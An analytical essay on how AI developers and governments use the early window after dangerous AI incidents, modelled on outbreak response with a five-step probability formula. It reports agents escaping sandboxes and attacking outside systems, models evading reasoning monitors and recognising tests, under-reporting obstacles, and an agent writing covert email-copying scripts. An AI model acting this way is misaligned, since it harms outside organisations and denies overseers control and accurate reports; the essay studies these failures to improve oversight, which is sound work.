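A power to compel is useful only if the government wants to use it. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the Justice Department formed an AI task force in the autumn, and that its founding memorandum calls for enforcement but also for protecting America's lead in AI. The White House's AI task force has similar aims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said the goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to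 do so responsibly. He argued that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. The other vice chair, Emil Michael, worried that Congress might write rules that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

Officials with these aims might prefer to keep an alarming report quiet. Secrecy alone would not waste the early window, because the government could still privately make the developer stop its tests until it had fixed the problem. The danger is greater if the government also wants the developer to carry on, because then both would know of the hazard and neither would act. In Sverdlovsk the Soviet state ran the laboratory, investigated the deaths and controlled the news, so nobody inside the country could overrule it.

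American developers face several authorities with different aims. California and New York have written their own AI laws, and more than 15 states opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A federal official who wanted a developer to stay silent would have to persuade all of these authorities. This protection may not last, because the Justice Department's task force has taken over the work of a group that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

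A more ordinary problem is finding people who can check what a developer reports. Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's contributors has since moved to the Californian office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, which gives a sense of the competition for staff.

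An agency can hire outside auditors instead. California has passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. An annual audit would probably miss most early windows, since the early window at OpenAI lasted less than seven weeks. Auditors could still check whether a developer keeps its logs and has a working reporting procedure, which would make it harder to hide an incident later.

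The federal government seems unlikely to do the checking routinely. The Justice Department said in December that existing laws apply to AI but that it would not act as a "general regulator" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

### Developers under different governments

A government can compel only the companies within its jurisdiction. Chinese developers report to Chinese authorities, and the rules the Future of Life Institute describes mainly concern unlawful content and misuse by customers, not models that escape during testing. If a Chinese developer discovered that its agents had escaped, California and New York would probably not learn of it unless the developer also did business there.

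Once a government has received a report from one of its own companies, it has to decide whether to tell other countries, just as it would with an outbreak. It may fear that disclosure would hurt its companies' exports, or it may not want a rival power to learn what those companies' models can do.

For outbreaks, a treaty at least defines what states must report, and a body may publish if they refuse. AI has no equivalent with worldwide membership. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to make agreements with countries outside the EU to exchange confidential information. These could help allies warn each other, but neither side has to make them.

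A treaty for AI modelled on the health regulations would also have limited influence on the countries that matter most. In Ge's study, WHO's new power changed the behaviour of states politically distant from the United States and its allies. The United States already had little to fear from other countries' bans. A body that published unofficial reports about AI incidents might pressure a small country with one ambitious developer, but the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would probably feel the least pressure.

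National laws are easier to revise than treaties. The revision of the health regulations began eight years before WHO's first alert about SARS and took effect more than four years after it. California's recommendations came four months after the Hugging Face attack. A single legislature could require developers to report control incidents and serious near misses that harm nobody, without waiting for 196 countries to agree.

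## How the differences combine over an early window

A law that makes developers report hazards helps only if the developer has noticed the hazard and somebody acts on the report in time. Being able to switch a model off doesn't help if staff misread the warning signs. Each difference between outbreaks and AI incidents changes one step toward a remedy, so their combined effect depends on how the steps affect one another.

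### A chain of five chances

To use an early window, someone first has to detect the hazard (with chance *d*) and read the evidence correctly (*r*), at least well enough to see that it calls for action. The holder may then repair the problem alone (*h*). If it doesn't, the news has to get out in time, through disclosure or exposure (*s*), and other people have to act on it successfully (*o*). If each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well, the overall chance of using the window is

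*d* × *r* × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s* × *o*]

The values in the table are invented. The developer has a higher *h* because it can switch its model off, and a lower *s* because a sealed test has no patients or travellers to raise the alarm. Its *r* is lower because a transcript is harder to interpret than a laboratory result. The gap in *d* is small because a developer has complete logs, but far more of them than anyone can read. Health authorities also have more practice helping with outbreaks than anyone has dealing with another company's AI model.

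| Chance | Outbreak | Developer | Developer's overall result with the outbreak's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 26% |
| Read correctly (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Repaired by the holder alone (*h*) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Disclosed or exposed in time (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Others act successfully (*o*) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 23% |
| **Overall chance** | **31%** | **22%** | |

For the outbreak, 64% of cases are detected and correctly read (0.8 × 0.8), and someone deals with 48% of those in time, which gives an overall chance of 31%. The developer detects and correctly reads only 35% of its hazards. It deals with a larger share of those in time, 64%, but its overall chance is still lower, at 22%.

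Multiplying five chances together nearly always gives a low figure, so the last column is more useful than either percentage by itself. Only *r* and *h* change the developer's result by more than a few points. If the developer read its evidence as well as a health ministry does, its chance would be 36%, higher than the outbreak's. The two chances are equal when *r* is about 0.69. If the developer had only as much control as a government has over a virus, its chance would fall to 10%.

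### The values nobody has measured

So the comparison depends heavily on *r*, whose value nobody knows. OpenAI's responders misread the signs on 27 June, and Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents was too favourable. But these cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they probably make developers look worse at reading evidence than they are.

The chance of detection is hardly better known. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. How many more they missed is unknown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests with tools, for models at least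 as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If this wider coverage raised *d* from 0.7 to 0.9, the developer's overall chance would go from 22% to 29%.

There is almost no experience from which to estimate *o*, because outsiders have rarely had to fix a hazard for a developer. But *o* has little effect on the developer's result, which would stay between 21% and 24% even if *o* were 0 or 1, because the news so seldom gets out.

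The value of *h* combines whether a developer can repair the problem and whether it does so properly. A developer can nearly always stop its own test, but *h* is only 0.6 because the developer may stop too little or start again too soon.

### Disclosing what the developer doesn't understand

If every hazard the holder had correctly identified were disclosed in time, the chance of using the window would rise from 31% to 49% for the outbreak, but only from 22% to 28% for the developer. On these figures, concealment leads to fewer missed windows in AI than in disease, because a developer that has correctly identified a hazard can usually fix it.

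This result assumes, however, that the holder understands the evidence before deciding whether to share it. A developer could also hand over records that it finds puzzling or thinks are harmless. If outsiders caught and acted on two in five of the hazards that the developer had misread, the overall chance would be 42%. Most of the benefit of disclosure would then come from cases that the developer would never have thought worth reporting, and a law that covers only incidents the developer has judged dangerous would leave them out.

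Inside the company, a rule for stopping can partly substitute for a better understanding of AI models. Suppose staff have to pause anything they can't clear, and this stops 60% of the hazards they would otherwise have misread. This has the same effect as raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8, which brings the chance to 36%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its responders is an example. Its monitoring system also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes, and a total of an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face. The rule doesn't help with behaviour that the monitor misclassifies as harmless.

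### One organisation's judgement

In AI development, control, which seems reassuring, and secrecy, which seems worrying, together make the outcome depend on a few people in one company. In the example, 94% of the developer's successes come from its own repairs, compared with 42% for the government. If the government or developer repaired nothing itself, outsiders would still use the window in 22% of outbreaks, but in only 3.5% of AI cases.

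Those few people also leave. By mid-August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety or alignment work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders have no way to check whether their successors are as good.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued there that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios points out that nothing guarantees that they will. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds the same gap in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets public goals but says they are not "hard commitments". Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on the company, however.

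A mistaken judgement can also make repair and disclosure fail together. The formula treats them as separate chances, so that one can make up for the failure of the other, but a developer that wrongly believes it has fixed a problem sees no reason to warn anybody. OpenAI was in this position on 7 July, when it restarted its hacking tests after a repair that lasted about a day.

### Rivals and unclear evidence

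A developer runs into trouble when the evidence is unclear and its rivals are close. It can cope with unclear evidence if pausing wouldn't set it back much, and with close rivals if the evidence is clear.

In the earlier example, an 18% chance of danger easily justified a pause that lost the developer 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 100. Now suppose that rivals would use the pause to get ahead, so the developer would lose 25 units by pausing. A pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 25%, so at 18% the developer carries on. If its evidence were as good as a positive laboratory test, which gave a 91% chance, it would pause despite its rivals.

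Such a developer has a legitimate reason to wait for better evidence. It also has a motive to keep finding the evidence unclear, and the people judging the evidence may not notice that motive in themselves.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its means of controlling them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument about what happens if one developer pauses and others do not. Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

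Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training that summer. By then they had clear evidence that their agents would attack real companies, whatever the reason. They also paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. It is harder to guess what either would do if it thought there was an 18% chance of a problem and its rival had none.

### Four developers with the same problem

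Suppose four developers face the same hazard and each has an 80% chance of using its own window, far better than the 22% in the example. The chance that all four do so is only 41% (0.8⁴). To raise that to 80%, each developer would need about a 95% chance.

This matters most for hazards where one failure is enough to hurt everyone, such as copies of a model that spread across the internet. If the harm stays with the developer that failed and its customers, the average is a better guide than the chance that all four succeed. The four chances are also not fully independent. Because their models are so similar, developers will tend to succeed or fail together, so all four will succeed somewhat more often than 41% of the time.

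A developer that quietly fixes the problem does not help the other three. If the first developer to solve the problem published its solution, and this raised the others' chances to 95%, all four would succeed about 69% of the time. The gain depends on the first developer having a solution to share, because if it fails, its competitors learn from the accident instead.

A finished software fix can protect almost no one for months, even when nobody is hiding anything. This happened with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew then that the flaw was a security risk, and no new version came out. Anyone using the published version was still exposed. OpenAI's agents found the flaw during tests in the autumn,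 and OpenAI told Brotli's maintainers, who then released updated versions.

An outside tester that works with several developers can pass on a warning too. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the limits of one of its tests. OpenAI later said it would bring together other laboratories, government institutes and independent evaluators to agree on safer ways to run such tests.

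### OpenAI's two pauses

The months after the Hugging Face attack are a rough test of these ideas because OpenAI had by then detected a hazard, understood at least part of it, and told the public.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
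| 20 September | Paused training again after a research model reached the internet |
| Late September | Dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 23 October | Told the public that training had resumed |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs, tests and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said that the new safeguards had come at great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At the revenue it had reportedly reached by October, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The delay to its research was surely a bigger loss, but nobody has published a figure for it.

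OpenAI used the time to separate its test environments from the internet and from each other, extend its monitoring, and train its models to respect limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers some evidence that the training worked. The company gave models the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging if Astra believed the situation was real. But thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as highly aware of being tested, often without putting this into words, so the 0% may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test.

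The large run had been going for 23 days when another research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement that the agents had escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. Some of these routes were probably open on 28 August, so OpenAI had restarted training before it finished the repair.

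OpenAI reacted much faster the second time. In the spring and summer, it blocked the hacking test 55 days after an internal team noticed the agents' internet access. In September, OpenAI's count of 11 days implies that the pause began on the day of the incident. Monitoring and readiness to stop, the *d* and *r* of the formula, had improved greatly in two months.

Outsiders could not tell whether the second repair was any better than the first. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models 22 days before it said so publicly. It reported that the agents had found no internet route that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from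 the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of decision, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to launch within weeks. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No outsider seems to have forced the decision. A developer saw a problem in its own tests and acted before customers had the model, which is what a high *h* means.

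GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later. According to the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's safety documentation, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

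GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on the model that was never released, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6. thezvi interprets the flat scores as a loss of ground because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve.

For example, under the formula, if a new model lowered *d* from 0.7 to 0.6 and *r* from 0.5 to 0.4, the developer's chance of using the window would drop from 22% to 15%. The developer would have to raise *h* from 0.6 to about 0.93 to get back to 22% through better repairs alone.

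Repairs can also create new problems. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour might come from safety training that teaches models to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). OpenAI published the case within weeks and admitted that it was unsure of the cause. This was a faster and more candid report than it gave about the wiki.

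### What outsiders did with the news

Disclosure also let other people act. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so those organisations can at least change passwords and check their systems. On 25 September it disclosed that agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports.

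On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to the business site Inc. Russia, the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, and the state wants the court to make the company change how it develops and tests its models. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety, and objects that the suit singles it out for risks that every large developer faces. Whether it neglects safety is for the court to decide. Other large developers may well face the same risks, but that is also a reason to examine them more closely.

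Around the same time, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four research groups access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their work or hide what they do. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. Still, a group that sees records before the company has explained them could catch some of the company's misreadings.

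These responses took months. California sued 18 weeks after the attack, when OpenAI had already paused and restarted twice. The lawsuit came too late to influence those decisions, though it may change how the company behaves in the next window.

### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic stopped less than OpenAI did. After its July disclosures, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until someone reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

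A narrower pause can be better if the company stops the right parts. Anthropic kept individual environments closed until they met a condition, which makes more sense than closing them for a fixed number of days. But Anthropic chose the environments, the condition and the reviewers while it still had no settled explanation of why its models had misbehaved.

Anthropic's later delays had other reasons. NDTV reports that the company put off the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month to protect the model against theft. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said on 30 November that the next such training run would wait at least six weeks, until January, and that no incident had caused the delay. It is unclear whether the two delays overlap.

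Amodei also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. He said the wait could lengthen over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost too small to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. If so, waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days in total.

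The wait could still be useful if 14 days were long enough to find a serious fault in a new model, but Anthropic took almost three times as long to correct its explanation of the July incidents.

### Used, partly used or extended

Whether the two companies used their windows depends partly on which hazard one has in mind.

The case that they used them is strongest for the narrow hazard of agents escaping from badly isolated tests. OpenAI closed the routes it found, began to monitor far more of its training, caught the next escape while the model's access was still limited, and gave up a release. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found signs of internet access, and fixed the environments before reopening them. Compared with OpenAI's inaction in June, this is a large change in a short time.

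*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports a middle view. Neither company stopped everything, and the post describes both as far from the kind of pause that campaigners want. But each held back the parts of its work it could not trust until precautions were in place, and the post describes that restraint as substantial. The escape of 20 September also fits this view, because it showed that the August repairs were real but incomplete. So does the lack of outside checks on later repairs.

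On the third view, the companies only bought time. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is right, the window for that hazard closes between March and September 2027, and a developer that stops for two weeks delays that date by two weeks at most, or by less if other developers carry on. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet two months after the second pause began, the company had released a more capable model that was harder to monitor in some tests.

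thezvi reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic. The company defends its place in the race by saying that its good practices spread to competitors. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that they do, but thinks that Anthropic's example also makes competitors race harder, and that even its best practices fall well short of what is needed.

Extra time helps if developers use it to try again. In the example, a second independent attempt would raise the chance of using the window from 22% to 40%. But one company's attempts are seldom independent. If it misreads the evidence for the same reason each time, its chance can never rise above 50%, the value of *r*, however long the window stays open. OpenAI missed at least three opportunities between late May and early July.

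The middle view best fits the escapes from test environments, because the companies made real repairs that outsiders have not yet confirmed. For the broader hazard, that each new model may be harder to understand and control than the last, "extended" seems more accurate. The pauses were short, and the published tests of GPT-6.2 give little sign that oversight caught up in the meantime. OpenAI could resolve part of this by publishing GPT-6.1's results on the same tests, which would show whether the extra two months fixed the faults that led it to hold the model back.
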